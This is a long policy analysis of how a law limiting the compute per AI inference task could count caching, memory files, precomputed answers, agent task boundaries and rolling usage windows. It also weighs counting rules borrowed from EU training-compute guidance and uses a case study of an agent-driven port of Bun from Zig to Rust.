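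Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a cache that lasts five minutes by default, or an hour at a higher price. Each use resets this lifetime, which is counted from the start of the request, so an answer that takes four minutes leaves one minute for the follow-up by default. OpenAI keeps caches for its newer models for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours for a higher charge. In Google's *Context caching*, a cache lasts an hour by default, and the charge depends on how long the customer keeps it. Microsoft typically clears its in-memory caches after 5 to 10 minutes without use, but also offers retention of up to 24 hours.

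### An agent that takes 100 turns

Suppose an agent takes 100 turns and adds 2,000 tokens to its context at each one. Without a cache, it processes 2,000 tokens at the first turn, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 10.1 million input tokens

With a perfect cache, the agent processes only the new tokens at each turn, or 200,000 in total. Without a cache, it processes about fifty times as many tokens for the same work. It would exceed the earlier limit of 2e16 FLOP, or 100,000 tokens, at turn 10 without a cache and at turn 51 with one.

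The largest omission in this example is attention. A cache saves the model from recomputing old keys and values, but each new token still has to be compared with all of them. As a rough estimate:

attention FLOP per token = 4 × layers × width × number of earlier tokens

The width here is 10,240, so each earlier token adds about 3.3 million FLOP to the compute for each new token. Once the context reaches 61,000 tokens, attention takes as much compute per token as the parameters do.

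| | Perfect cache | No cache |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens processed | 200,000 | 10.1 million |
| FLOP for the parameters | 4.0e16 | 2.0e18 |
| FLOP for attention | 6.6e16 | 2.2e18 |
| Total FLOP | 1.1e17 | 4.2e18 |

Counting attention reduces the gap from fifty-fold to about forty-fold. It has a larger effect on the absolute count, since the agent with a cache uses over two and a half times the compute estimated from its tokens alone and would exceed the limit at turn 33 instead of turn 51. Many recent models restrict attention in some layers to nearby tokens, which reduces this extra compute, but outsiders usually don't know by how much.

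The example also leaves out the tokens the model generates. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each turn, its output adds another 50,000 tokens over the run. In Anthropic's system, a call caches the content of the request but not the response, so the records count the model's answer once as output and again as new input at the next turn.

### What the usage records show

Providers already report much of what a rule on caching would need. Ansari's third mechanism for governing inference (M3) separates cache hits from misses and hidden reasoning from the visible answer. Ansari found it in production at all four providers surveyed and rated it deployable today. Anthropic's records have separate fields for tokens read from the cache, tokens written to it and reasoning tokens, and OpenAI's have close equivalents. Google also reports how many tokens came from a cache.

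Anthropic and OpenAI report cached input differently. Anthropic's "input_tokens" field covers only the text after the last cached part, so if a user asks a 50-token question about a cached document of 200,000 tokens, the field reads 50. OpenAI's input total includes cached tokens, so it would show about 200,050 for the same exchange. A regulator who compared the two fields without adjustment would conclude that OpenAI's model had received about 4,000 times as much input.

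The records also exist mainly for billing. OpenAI warns that its minimum cache lifetime guarantees the lower price for cached tokens but not that every request reuses stored results. A token billed as cached may therefore have been processed again.

### Three counting rules

A limit could count the operations the hardware performs, or all the tokens presented to the model, whether or not they came from a cache. It could also count the first reading of a text once and assign a share of it to each later use. The table applies these three rules to the 100-turn agent, using tokens and ignoring attention. In the middle column, the user takes a long break before turns 26, 51 and 76, and the cache expires each time.

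| Rule | No breaks | Three long breaks | A long break before every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | 200,000 | 500,000 | 10.1 million |
| All tokens presented | 10.1 million | 10.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Share of the first reading | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Counting operations most closely reflects the computation performed, but it makes the total depend on how quickly the user replies. Two users can get the same work from the agent but reach a limit of 100,000 tokens at different turns. One who replies immediately after turn 25 can continue to turn 50 within the limit. One who goes to lunch after turn 25 exceeds it at turn 26, because the model has to read 50,000 old tokens again.

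Paying customers have had a similar problem. InfoQ (2026) reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of context returns after an idle hour. The next message misses the cache entirely and uses up a significant part of the user's allowance. On the model in these examples, that message would take 1.8e17 FLOP even without counting attention, nine times the limit. Anthropic tried to reduce this processing by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. But a bug repeated the deletion at every turn, which caused further cache misses, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic believes this is why some users' limits ran out faster than expected. Under a legal limit on operations, that extra compute would also have counted against the users' tasks.

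Users can't always avoid cache misses by replying promptly. OpenAI stores each cache on a particular machine, and heavy traffic can send a request to a different one. An agent may also wait more than five minutes for a tool to finish. The rule would give developers a reason to waste a little work by sending small requests just to keep the cache alive.

Counting all tokens presented removes the effect of timing, and the customer's own software can check the total. However, it penalises agents that work in small steps. An agent that adds 200,000 tokens in 100 turns of 2,000 presents 10.1 million tokens in total, compared with 1.1 million if it adds them in 10 turns of 20,000. An agent that runs one test, reads the result and then picks the next would therefore reach the limit much sooner than one that runs twenty tests together.

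Companies use both rules in their rate limits, which restrict how many tokens a customer can use per minute. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, tokens read from the cache don't count toward the input limit, so a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens per minute and an 80% cache hit rate can send 10 million. OpenAI counts cached tokens in full. Over the whole run, the 100-turn agent with a perfect cache would count 200,000 tokens toward its input limit under Anthropic's rule and 10.1 million under OpenAI's.

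The third rule gives a stable total for a single task, since the shares always add up to one reading. But it leaves out the compute for any rereading, which is about 98% of the total in the last column. It is also harder to apply when several tasks use the same text, because nobody knows how large each share should be until the last use.

A drafter could avoid that problem by counting each use of a cached token as a fixed fraction of a new one, as providers do in their prices. Writing to OpenAI's 30-minute cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading from it costs 0.1 times that price on most of its newer models. At those weights, the 100-turn agent would count as 1.24 million tokens. Anthropic charges only 0.025 times the normal input price for cached reads on Claude Fable 5.1, which would lower the count to about 500,000. Prices are a commercial decision, so a law would need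 a weight based on compute. For this agent on this model, a weight of about 0.03 would cover the compute used for attention. The right weight changes with the amount of new text at each turn, because every new token must be compared with the cached ones.

### Summaries, memory files and search indexes

A cache holds exact intermediate results, and most expire within hours. Software also keeps work in forms that last longer. For example, when a conversation gets too long, an agent can write a summary and continue from that.

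Suppose the 100-turn agent stops after turn 50, replaces its 100,000 tokens of context with a 5,000-token summary, and continues. With a perfect cache, writing the summary and reading it back each add 5,000 tokens to the operations performed, raising the total by 5%. The number of tokens presented falls from 10.1 million to about 5.5 million. Summarising therefore increases the agent's compute use under the rule that counts operations performed, but reduces it under the rule that counts tokens presented.

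The agent can also save the summary as a memory file and use it in a new request next month. That request would contain 5,000 tokens, although the agent read another 100,000 to produce the file. Counting only the operations in the new request leaves out the earlier work. Aguirre's causal rule would include it, along with the training of the model. Whether the new request continues the old task is a separate question about when a task ends.

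Search indexes move even more work out of the request. *PACE* (2026) compared systems that answer questions from a collection of 2,056 facts. One of them, HippoRAG 2, made 4,096 model calls to build its index and then 18 calls to retrieve facts for 18 questions. The paper's own system, PACEMAKER, made no model calls to build its index and 72 to retrieve the facts. A limit that started counting when the question arrived would show one call per question for HippoRAG 2 and four for PACEMAKER. With the index spread over the 18 questions, HippoRAG 2 made about 229 calls per question. It would need around 1,365 questions on the same index to match PACEMAKER's average. (A call that extracts facts from a sentence may be much smaller than one that plans a search, so the comparison in FLOP could differ.)

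Engineers often leave this work out when they measure a service. *SAGE* (2026), which describes another memory system, treats building the index as offline startup work that a service shouldn't count toward every request. That is reasonable for measuring how long users wait, but developers also deliberately move computation to this stage. *Panini* (2026) describes a system that does more work when it stores information so that it can do less when it answers. It answered with 2 to 30 times fewer tokens in its context than competing systems.

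### Answers prepared before the question

Software can also prepare answers before anyone asks for them. *Context Recycling for Long-Horizon LLM Inference* (2026) describes a nightly job of about 40 minutes that updates a company's business figures, looks for anomalies and reruns the previous day's 50 most common queries. An employee who asks one of those questions in the morning can get a stored answer, so the request takes very little compute. Some of the other stored answers may never be used.

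Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how much of the work for a request can be done before it arrives, in *Sleep-time Compute*. They split mathematics problems into a context and a question. In one competition problem, the context explains a game in which two players take turns removing one or four counters from a stack. The question asks how many starting stacks let the second player win. A model first received only the context and wrote notes that might be useful later, such as which stack sizes are losing positions. It then received the question together with those notes.

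The tests used thousands of school-level problems and 60 from the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With preparation, models needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school-level problems and up to 18% on the AIME problems. However, OpenAI's o1 gained little, and on the school-level problems, models with a large token budget after the question did slightly better without preparation.

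If the fivefold saving applied to the 150,000-token job from the earlier examples, the job would use only 30,000 tokens after the request. That would put it below the 100,000-token limit without reducing total compute, which might well rise. Lin and colleagues also compared preparation with drawing several samples and found that preparation usually did better for the same number of tokens. That comparison counts only tokens used after the question, so it doesn't show which method needs less compute overall.

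They report one saving that does include preparation. With ten questions about the same context, the average cost per question fell by up to a factor of 2.5. But they weighted each token generated after the question at ten times a token generated before it, because fast answers are more expensive to provide. With this weighting, cost can fall while compute rises. Suppose a question normally takes 10,000 tokens, and 50,000 tokens of preparation reduce that to 2,000. For a single question, the weighted cost falls from 100,000 to 70,000, while the tokens generated rise from 10,000 to 52,000. Preparation would reduce total tokens only if there were at least seven questions about the same context.

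Lin and colleagues also had a separate model calculate how likely each question was, given its context, and found that preparation helped more when the question was easier to predict. In a more realistic test, agents had to identify which files to change in a software project. Preparation saved at most about a third of the later tokens, and agents with a large budget did better without it. These constraints would reduce the effect on ordinary use, but they offer less protection against evasion, because someone who wants to avoid a compute limit already knows the question and can have the agent prepare for it.

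*Anticipate and Learn*, a follow-up by Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), describes ProAct, an agent that guesses what the user will need next. Between messages, ProAct lists likely requests, scores them and gathers evidence for the most promising. After a user schedules a project review, for instance, it may start collecting material for the meeting. In 200 simulated scenarios, ProAct reduced the number of turns needed to finish by 14.8%, from 8.1 to 6.9 on average, and the rate of false statements by 28.1%. Hu and colleagues built the scenarios around needs that follow predictably from earlier ones, so real users would probably benefit less. They would also leave more of the prepared material unused, and a per-request count can't assign the compute spent on that material to any request.

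### Dividing shared work among requests

Suppose a company's agent reads two million tokens of product manuals and builds an index, which takes 4e17 FLOP. Over the following year, the agent uses the index to answer questions from 10,000 customers, and each answer takes another 3e14 FLOP.

If all the compute used to build the index counts toward the first request, that customer's question is at 20 times the limit and the other 9,999 are far below it. Providers' records for cached prompts work roughly this way, listing the cache write under the first request and only reads under later ones. Which customer comes first is arbitrary, and a developer can easily do the work before any customer's request. Anthropic and OpenAI both let a program load a prompt into the cache before any user arrives, by sending a request that produces no output.

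As with the queued job that served 50 requests, counting the full amount toward every request puts all 10,000 questions over the limit. Their totals would add up to 4e21 FLOP, about 1,200 times the compute the company used for the index and the questions together. This method might suit a rule about how much computation contributes to an answer, but it would count a question about a washing machine as a major computation.

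Dividing the index's compute equally adds only 4e13 FLOP to each question. But if only ten customers ever ask a question, each share is 4e16 FLOP, twice the limit. Whether the first customer's request was legal would depend on how many requests came later, so software couldn't use this rule to stop a task while it was running.

Leaving shared work out of every request's total is the simplest rule, but also the easiest to abuse. A user could have an agent spend 1e18 FLOP on "background research" and then ask a short question that uses the results. A law could reduce this problem by treating preparation as a task with its own total. Building the company's index would then exceed the limit once, and the customers' questions would stay under the limit. The compute used by the nightly job and ProAct's unused research would also count toward a task.

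A user could still split one job into 90,000 tokens of preparation and a request of 90,000, each within the limit. To catch this, the law would have to add the two together when the same user commissioned the preparation and used the result. A single company may have the records to do this, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't share caches between organisations, and OpenAI lets a developer keep separate cache accounts for each customer. But a memory file is ordinary text, so a user can copy it to another provider, which would see only a long prompt.

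## Agents that run for days or resume later

A request that reuses last month's notes may continue an old task or start a new one, depending on when the old task ended. The end is easy to identify when a chatbot answers a question. It is harder to identify for an agent, which may stop for the night, receive a different goal halfway through, or start up every morning for years.

### The episode and what deployed agents lack

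Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has a unit called the episode, with a definite start and end. In chess, an episode starts with the pieces in their opening positions and ends at checkmate, a draw or a resignation. The software then resets the board, so nothing left on the old board affects the next game. The goal is also the same in every game. We can therefore count the compute for one game from its first move to its last.

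Researchers usually divide problems with no natural end, such as controlling the heating in a building, into episodes with a time limit. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of practice environments, an episode is "terminated" if it reaches a final state and "truncated" if an outside limit cuts it short.

An agent in ordinary use may have no fixed goal, because a user who asks for a holiday plan can change the destination and then ask the agent to book the trip. The work may also have no final state. Unlike a chess game, a software project has no definite end, because somebody can always report another bug. The work may also span several contexts, since an agent can continue from a summary or leave notes for a new copy of itself.

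### Six possible end points

Four agents show how much the end point matters. They all run on the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which can process 100,000 tokens within the limit of 2e16 FLOP, and they process each token only once.

- The overnight agent uses 70,000 tokens on a research report before its user closes the laptop at 6 p.m. It uses another 70,000 after 9 a.m.
- The redirected agent uses 70,000 tokens looking for an office in Leeds. Its user then asks for Manchester instead, which takes another 70,000.
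- The email agent wakes at 7 a.m. every day in a new session and uses 5,000 tokens to sort the new messages, or 150,000 in 30 days.
- The relay agent uses 70,000 tokens on a programming job, then writes notes and hands them to a fresh copy in a new session. The copy uses another 70,000.

The table gives the number of tasks in each job. Only the jobs that count as one task exceed the limit.

| A task ends when | Overnight | Redirected | Email, 30 days | Relay |
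|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent meets the goal | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 30 | 1 |
| The session closes | 1 or 2 | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| A human gives a new instruction | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent has been idle for eight hours | 2 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| The context restarts | 1 | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| A budget of 80,000 tokens runs out | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Counting compute until the agent meets its goal comes closest to what people mean by a piece of work, but somebody has to state the goal and judge the result. The email agent's goal could be to keep the inbox in order, which it never finishes, or to sort this morning's messages, which takes a few minutes. The redirected agent never finds an office in Leeds, so the law would also have to treat a task as over when the user abandons it. Developers could keep every count low by writing very small goals.

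Sessions are easier to count because software already opens and closes them, but this lets the software's developer determine the count. One product may keep the overnight agent's session open until morning, while another closes it after an hour. A developer could also close every session at 90,000 tokens.

If each new human instruction starts a new task, the redirected agent's work is split where most people would split it. The overnight agent's count depends on whether its user has to type "continue" in the morning, much as a typed "yes" could interrupt Aguirre's causal count. The email agent's only instruction came when its user set it up, so its task never ends and exceeds the limit on day 21. That might suit a law aimed at unsupervised work, where the total should keep growing until someone intervenes, but it seems a poor fit for sorting email.

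A provider can measure an idle period without making judgments about goals, but its length is hard to choose. An eight-hour period would split the overnight job in two. A 24-hour period would keep that job whole, but it would also count all the email agent's mornings as one task, because the agent is idle for slightly less than a day between them. Under the eight-hour period, a tool that takes nine hours to run would end a task even if the agent were only waiting for the result.

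Ending a task when the context restarts splits up large jobs the most, because they need restarts most often. If the agent processes each token once, no task can be larger than the context window. On a model with a 200,000-token window, no task would therefore reach a limit above 4e16 FLOP.

Using a compute budget to define where a task ends is circular. If a task ends when the agent has used 80,000 tokens, no task can exceed a limit of 100,000, however long the agent works. A budget can stop an agent for good only if the law has a separate test for whether the next run belongs to the same job.

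One such way is to count a run as part of the same task as an earlier run if it loads that run's saved context, files or notes. The overnight and relay agents would then each have one task. An email agent that keeps notes on who its user's colleagues are would also have a single task, which would never end.

### What the protocols call a task

Software engineers have had to define tasks too, so that programs can tell whether work is still under way. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let one agent delegate work to another, possibly at a different company. The receiving agent can reply with a plain message or create a task with its own ID. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists four states that end a task: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. A task can also pause while the agent waits for more input or authorisation. It stays the same task when the agent resumes,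 so an overnight pause wouldn't split it in two.

A finished A2A task can't restart. A2A's *Life of a Task* treats every follow-up or refinement as a new task, partly because this simplifies bookkeeping. In one example, a client's request for a picture of a sailboat and its later request to make the boat red are two tasks. In another, a trip to Helsinki becomes four tasks: a flight, a hotel, a snowmobile outing, and a spa reservation added to the hotel booking. If each took 40,000 tokens, none would exceed the limit of 100,000, though the whole trip would take 160,000.

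The four bookings share a context ID. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a program can use this ID to list all the tasks from one conversation or session. A limit could apply to that whole list, but the client's software could lower the count by leaving the old context ID out of a new message.

Whether a change starts a new task can also depend on when the user requests it. A client can attach the ID of an unfinished task to a new message, so a request for a red boat could stay within the original task if it arrived while the agent was waiting for input. The same request would start a new task if it arrived a minute after the agent finished the picture.

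A2A would also give a regulator little information about compute use. The protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the client doesn't learn what model or tools it uses. Ghumare describes a task as having an ID, a context ID, a state, a history and outputs. These fields don't include a token count, which somebody would have to add. Because an agent may answer without creating a task, a limit per A2A task could miss some of its work.

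The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, uses "task" for something much smaller. In Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a task is a single tool call that the tool's server will finish later. The server returns a task ID, and the agent's software checks back until the status is completed, failed or cancelled. The server alone determines whether a call becomes a task. In an example from an earlier version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the caller asked for the task and proposed how long it should last.

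An agent's own model calls fall outside its MCP tasks. An agent could generate a million tokens of reasoning between two slow tool calls, and neither task would include those tokens. A task may also involve no model at all, as in the specification's example of a weather lookup.

MCP statuses are also a poor guide to when computation stops. After a client cancels a task, the server has to acknowledge the message but doesn't have to stop working, so a count that ended at cancellation could miss compute. A task's stated lifetime is an unreliable end point too, because it can be unlimited and can change while the task is running. The "completed" status includes tool calls that returned an error. MCP exists to deliver results over unreliable connections, so these aren't faults in it. But a statute couldn't simply borrow the engineers' word "task", since A2A and MCP would give different counts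 for the same job.

### How evaluators and vendors stop a run

Evaluation runs are the closest match to a reinforcement learning episode because the evaluator controls when they start and end. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for testing models, runs each test item separately with its own starting instructions. The evaluator can stop a run after a set number of messages, tokens or seconds. Inspect can also measure working time, which excludes some waiting, such as delays when a model provider is overloaded. Time the agent spends paused counts toward a plain time limit but not toward a token limit.

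Inspect handles nested agents by letting token limits overlap. An evaluator can set one limit for the whole run and another for each subagent, and every token a subagent uses counts toward both. Suppose the limits are 1 million tokens for the run and 200,000 for each subagent. If ten subagents work one after another and each needs 150,000 tokens, none would exceed its own limit, but Inspect would stop the run during the seventh. The overall limit therefore works like a limit on the task tree, with a smaller limit on each branch.

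Companies offer similar settings for ordinary use. OpenAI's software for building agents stops a run after a set number of turns. Anthropic's Claude Code can stop an unattended run after a set number of turns or amount of spending. In both cases, the developer can then continue the same conversation with a new allowance. These settings protect customers from unexpectedly large bills, but they don't limit the whole job, because neither company has to determine where the job ends.

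An evaluator doesn't have that problem because they wrote the instructions and chose when to start. If they stop a run early, which Gymnasium calls truncation, they can score whatever the agent has produced so far. A legal limit would have to apply to work whose goal and starting point were chosen by someone else.

### How many tasks was the Bun port?

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a programming language that rules out many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the translation took 11 days with him as the only engineer, and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. These figures are his own, and he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

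Sumner began with about three hours of conversation, which Claude turned into a written guide to translating Zig into Rust. Agents then examined how long each piece of data should stay in memory and recorded the results in a second file for other agents to read. After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448.

He ran about 50 workflows in all, each a loop that assigned work to many agents. One agent made a change, at least two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers had separate context windows so that the first agent's reasoning wouldn't sway them. Up to 64 agents ran at once.

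Before Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun, the agents had processed 5.9 billion new input tokens and written 690 million. They had also read 72 billion tokens from caches. On the 100-billion-parameter model, the new and written tokens alone would take 1.3e21 FLOP, about 66,000 times the limit in these examples. (Anthropic doesn't publish the size of the model Sumner used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so the true figure could be quite different.)

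The port was one task if a task ends when the agents meet the goal, but the goal changed along the way. Sumner had planned to spend a week testing whether the new model could do the job at all, and he didn't expect it to work. A few days later, after the agents' code had passed a large share of Bun's tests, he decided to merge it. An auditor could not tell from the token records when the goal changed.

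It is also unclear when the agents finished. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, and his token figures stop there. Since then, his team has put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. A testing program now runs continuously to find inputs that break Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files). It sends each bug it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix for a human to review. This process has produced around 15 proposed fixes so far and has no planned end.

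Counting each workflow as one task gives about 50 tasks, but the boundaries between workflows weren't fixed either. About two minutes into the translation of the 1,448 files, the agents began to overwrite one another's work, so Sumner had Claude edit the workflow's instructions and then resume it. The resumed workflow could count as the same task or as a new one. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the outputs and asking Claude to change the loops, so counting a new task at every human instruction would probably give well over 50.

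An even smaller unit is an agent's work on one file in one context. If every author, reviewer and corrector started with a fresh context, translating the files once would have taken nearly 5,800 contexts, before the agents began on some 16,000 Rust compiler errors. Most of those agents knew about earlier decisions only from the two guide files. They were relay agents, and a rule that ended a task at each restart would split the port into thousands of tasks.

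A test based on idle time would be hard to apply even with good records. In Sumner's hourly chart of changes saved to the code, the longest gap is the four hours before midnight on 9 May. The agents may well have been busy during that time, since some tests were slow and the machine's disk sometimes froze for minutes. Whether they count as idle depends on whether the law defines activity by saved changes, tokens or messages from Sumner.

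The project seems best counted as one task if the law is concerned with how much computation goes into a single result. All the workflows contributed to one program, and the later ones depended on code that earlier ones had produced. But someone can reach that answer only after reading an account of the project. A provider that saw the model calls as they arrived would have had to infer it from them.

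### Adding up a customer's compute over a rolling window

A regulator could avoid having to decide when a task ends by adding up all the compute that one customer uses. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe a version of this, "compute accounting", for companies that rent out AI chips. The company estimates how much compute a customer has used on a cluster, whatever the customer was running. It can multiply the speed of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed rate of use, or measure the chips' activity directly.

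No single workload can use more compute than the customer's total, so if the total is below a threshold, every workload is too. The provider doesn't have to know where one workload stops and the next begins, or read any prompts. It already has the rental records for billing, and Heim and colleagues think customers would find those records very hard to falsify.

To apply this to inference, a law could add up each customer's compute over a rolling window, such as the past seven days. Work would drop out of the total seven days after it happened. A calendar week would be easier to get around, because a customer could use 90,000 tokens late on Sunday and another 90,000 early on Monday.

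The window gives sensible results for all four agents in the earlier table. The overnight, redirected and relay agents each use 140,000 tokens within two days, so they exceed the 100,000-token limit no matter how often they pause, restart or receive new instructions. The email agent uses 35,000 tokens in any seven days and never exceeds it. Splitting a job into smaller tasks doesn't help a developer avoid the limit, because every part still counts toward the same customer's total.

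The drawback is that unrelated work counts together. Somebody who has ten short exchanges a day with a chatbot, at 1,500 tokens each, uses 105,000 tokens in a week and exceeds the limit without asking for anything large. A business's total is even less informative. A company whose 40,000 employees each have ten such exchanges a day uses 6.6 billion tokens in 11 days, the same as the Bun port, not counting cached tokens. Heim and colleagues note that inference compute is related to how many copies of a model are running and how fast they run. A customer's total doesn't show how much of it went into any one task.

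Raising the limit to spare ordinary customers would let any of them put more compute into a single task unnoticed. It may be better to use the window as a screen. Customers below the limit would need no further attention, and those above it would have to show that their usage consisted of many separate tasks. Deciding what counts as one task would still be hard, but it would be necessary only for the largest customers.

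Companies that rent out chips would have to use a coarse screen. One H100 at full speed performs 2e16 FLOP in 20 seconds, so every customer would exceed the limit used in these examples almost immediately. With a limit of 1e21 FLOP a week, a customer with one chip could never exceed it, and a customer with ten could do so in about 28 hours. But chip rental records, unlike a model provider's, cover people who run their own copy of a model, including a stolen one.

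An agent can still exceed the limit in total by working slowly. If it uses 90,000 tokens a week, it always stays below the weekly limit, but in a year it uses 4.7 million, or 47 times the limit. In this respect, a rolling window limits the rate of use, and its seven-day length sets how long a burst can last. Extending the window to a year would catch this agent, but would also add together everything else its owner did that year.

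Customers can also split their work between accounts or providers. Heim and colleagues compare this with "structuring" in finance, where criminals break a large payment into small ones that banks don't have to report. Their example concerns training, where a customer could train part of a model with one provider and then move to another. They recommend that providers track the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer using compute fast enough to reach a threshold will stand out before reaching it.

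Identity checks help less with inference. Ansari points out that checks for training usually cover large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas a model provider receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from programs. Someone who opened five accounts and used 90,000 tokens a week on each would look like five ordinary users.

The limit also depends on who counts as the customer. Heim and colleagues leave services that offer ready-made models outside their main scope, though they say the same functions could help if a government wanted to regulate those services. A model provider's customer is often a company that builds an application for thousands of other people. If the window applies to that company, it combines the compute used by everyone on the application. If it applies to each user, the provider has to rely on the company to report who the users are.

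A window works better for a reporting duty than for a hard stop. If one team used up a company's allowance on a Monday, a hard stop would block every other team until the following Monday, even for a question that takes 1,500 tokens to answer.

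## How existing accounting rules draw a boundary

A rolling window postpones the question of what belongs to one task. Regulators and engineers have already answered similar questions about which computation belongs to one model, how much electricity to attribute to one prompt, and which payments make up one transaction. They didn't write these rules for AI tasks, so the rules apply here only by analogy, but each would give a drafter a definite answer to test.

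### Three rules for counting a model's training

The EU's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model, and companies can read that word in several ways. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes three rules.

- Include by default. The developer counts all computation that directly contributes to changes in the final model's parameters, and needs a clear reason to leave anything out.
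- Average two estimates. One comes from the chips: their number, top speed, running time and the share of top speed they reached. The other comes from the model's design, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.
- Ignore small items. The developer needn't track minor operations in detail if together they take less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

Default inclusion is easy to transfer, and Aguirre's causal count already works this way.

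The two estimates are harder to apply to a single task than to training, where they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 comparisons. A provider can estimate a task's computation from tokens and parameters, but many customers share the same chips and, as Erben and colleagues note, operators can't measure a chip's utilisation separately for each program running on it. The provider could still use the chips' total computation to check its task records as a whole. If the provider from the earlier example ran 3e22 FLOP on its chips in a day and its task records added up to 1e22, two-thirds of the computation would be missing from the records.

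The 20% allowance works only if it caps the combined share of everything the operator ignores. In the ten-subagent example, the lead agent used 5% of the tokens and each subagent just under 10%. If the operator could ignore any single item below 20%, it could ignore all eleven agents, and the task's total would be zero. With a combined cap, it could ignore two subagents, and the total would fall from 1.7e17 FLOP to 1.4e17, still nearly seven times the limit. The operator also couldn't apply the allowance while the agents were working, because it wouldn't yet know the total.

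### Two questions for doubtful cases

In ambiguous cases, Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or if it creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state.

One worked example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for one move took about 5.4e13 FLOP, while training on that move took only 1e11 FLOP. The search counts as training compute because the positions it produced reflected the program's current skill and would have been much less useful for training a different model. Counting only the parameter updates would have missed over 99% of the computation.

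It is less clear how to count compute for auxiliary models, which help to train another model. To train Tülu 405B to give answers that people prefer, the research institute AllenAI collected answers to a set of prompts from several outside models and from Tülu itself. Another model scored the answers, and AllenAI paired better answers with worse ones. It then trained Tülu on the pairs, using the probability that Tülu had given each answer before this stage as a reference point. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute for the answers and scores, which other developers could reuse, but count the compute for the reference probabilities, which are useful only for this model. Together, the reference probabilities and the training itself took about 5e20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4e25 FLOP used for the original model, so the 20% allowance would cover them. Yet this stage raised the model's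 average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

The Tülu case also shows that the second question is less exact than it looks. Some of the answers came from Tülu and so depended on its state, but Erben and colleagues still exclude them. In practice, their test is whether anyone else could reuse the product. They count the auxiliary model's own training only when the two models train each other.

For a task, the tests would be whether a computation writes part of the result and whether it produces something that only this task can use. They would exclude an index of product manuals that serves thousands of customers, but include "background research" that a user requests just before asking a short question. However, an agent's intermediate products are mostly text, and almost any text could be useful for some other job. An operator could make private notes look reusable by removing a few names.

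### Why the study leaves inference out

Erben and colleagues accept that best-of-n sampling and similar methods may let smaller models reach advanced capabilities. They still exclude inference from the training threshold, because the threshold applies to the developer and other companies adopt these methods after release. When a developer uses the same methods during training, that computation counts. Erben and colleagues add that a combined count of training and inference could be useful in some contexts.

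Their rule for combined models would work badly for tasks. If a developer builds one model from ten existing ones, each trained with 1e25 FLOP, the rule by default counts only the largest figure, 1e25, rather than the total, 1e26. They argue that such combinations mostly reuse abilities the parts already had, but concede that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. In the ten-subagent example, the same rule would count only the largest agent, at 1.6e16 FLOP, and the task would stay within the limit.

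### What the Commission counts

The European Commission (2025) takes a broader approach in its July guidelines for general-purpose models, under which providers should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

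| Computation used for | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's parameters | Count | Count |
| Generating private, reusable training data | Leave out | Count, including rejected samples |
| Generating publicly accessible training data | Leave out | Leave out |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out if only people learned from them |
| Training a teacher or scoring model | Leave out, unless it trains jointly with the main model | Leave out |

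The biggest difference concerns rejected samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Erben and colleagues see a difficulty, since the compute behind one good sample depends on how strict the filter is. That makes the compute hard to predict, but a developer who logs every sample can add it up. The Commission's reasoning also applies to a system that draws ten answers and returns one, so all ten would count.

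Three of the Commission's exclusions are also relevant to problems from earlier sections. Providers needn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since they may be unable to tell it from other public data. If the same exclusion applied when counting a task's compute, the count could ignore the compute behind AI-written web pages, which might otherwise put an agent over Aguirre's cap. However, one agent could then publish its notes and a second agent could read them without the compute behind them counting toward the second agent's total.

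Providers can also leave out computation that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as research that leads to better training methods. This exemption resembles Aguirre's for trials that a person discards, and it would let users lower a task's count in the same way.

The last exclusion covers intermediate results that a training system deletes to save memory and later recomputes. If a law limiting compute per task also excluded rereading after a cache expires, the 100-turn agent's compute count would not depend on how long its user was away.

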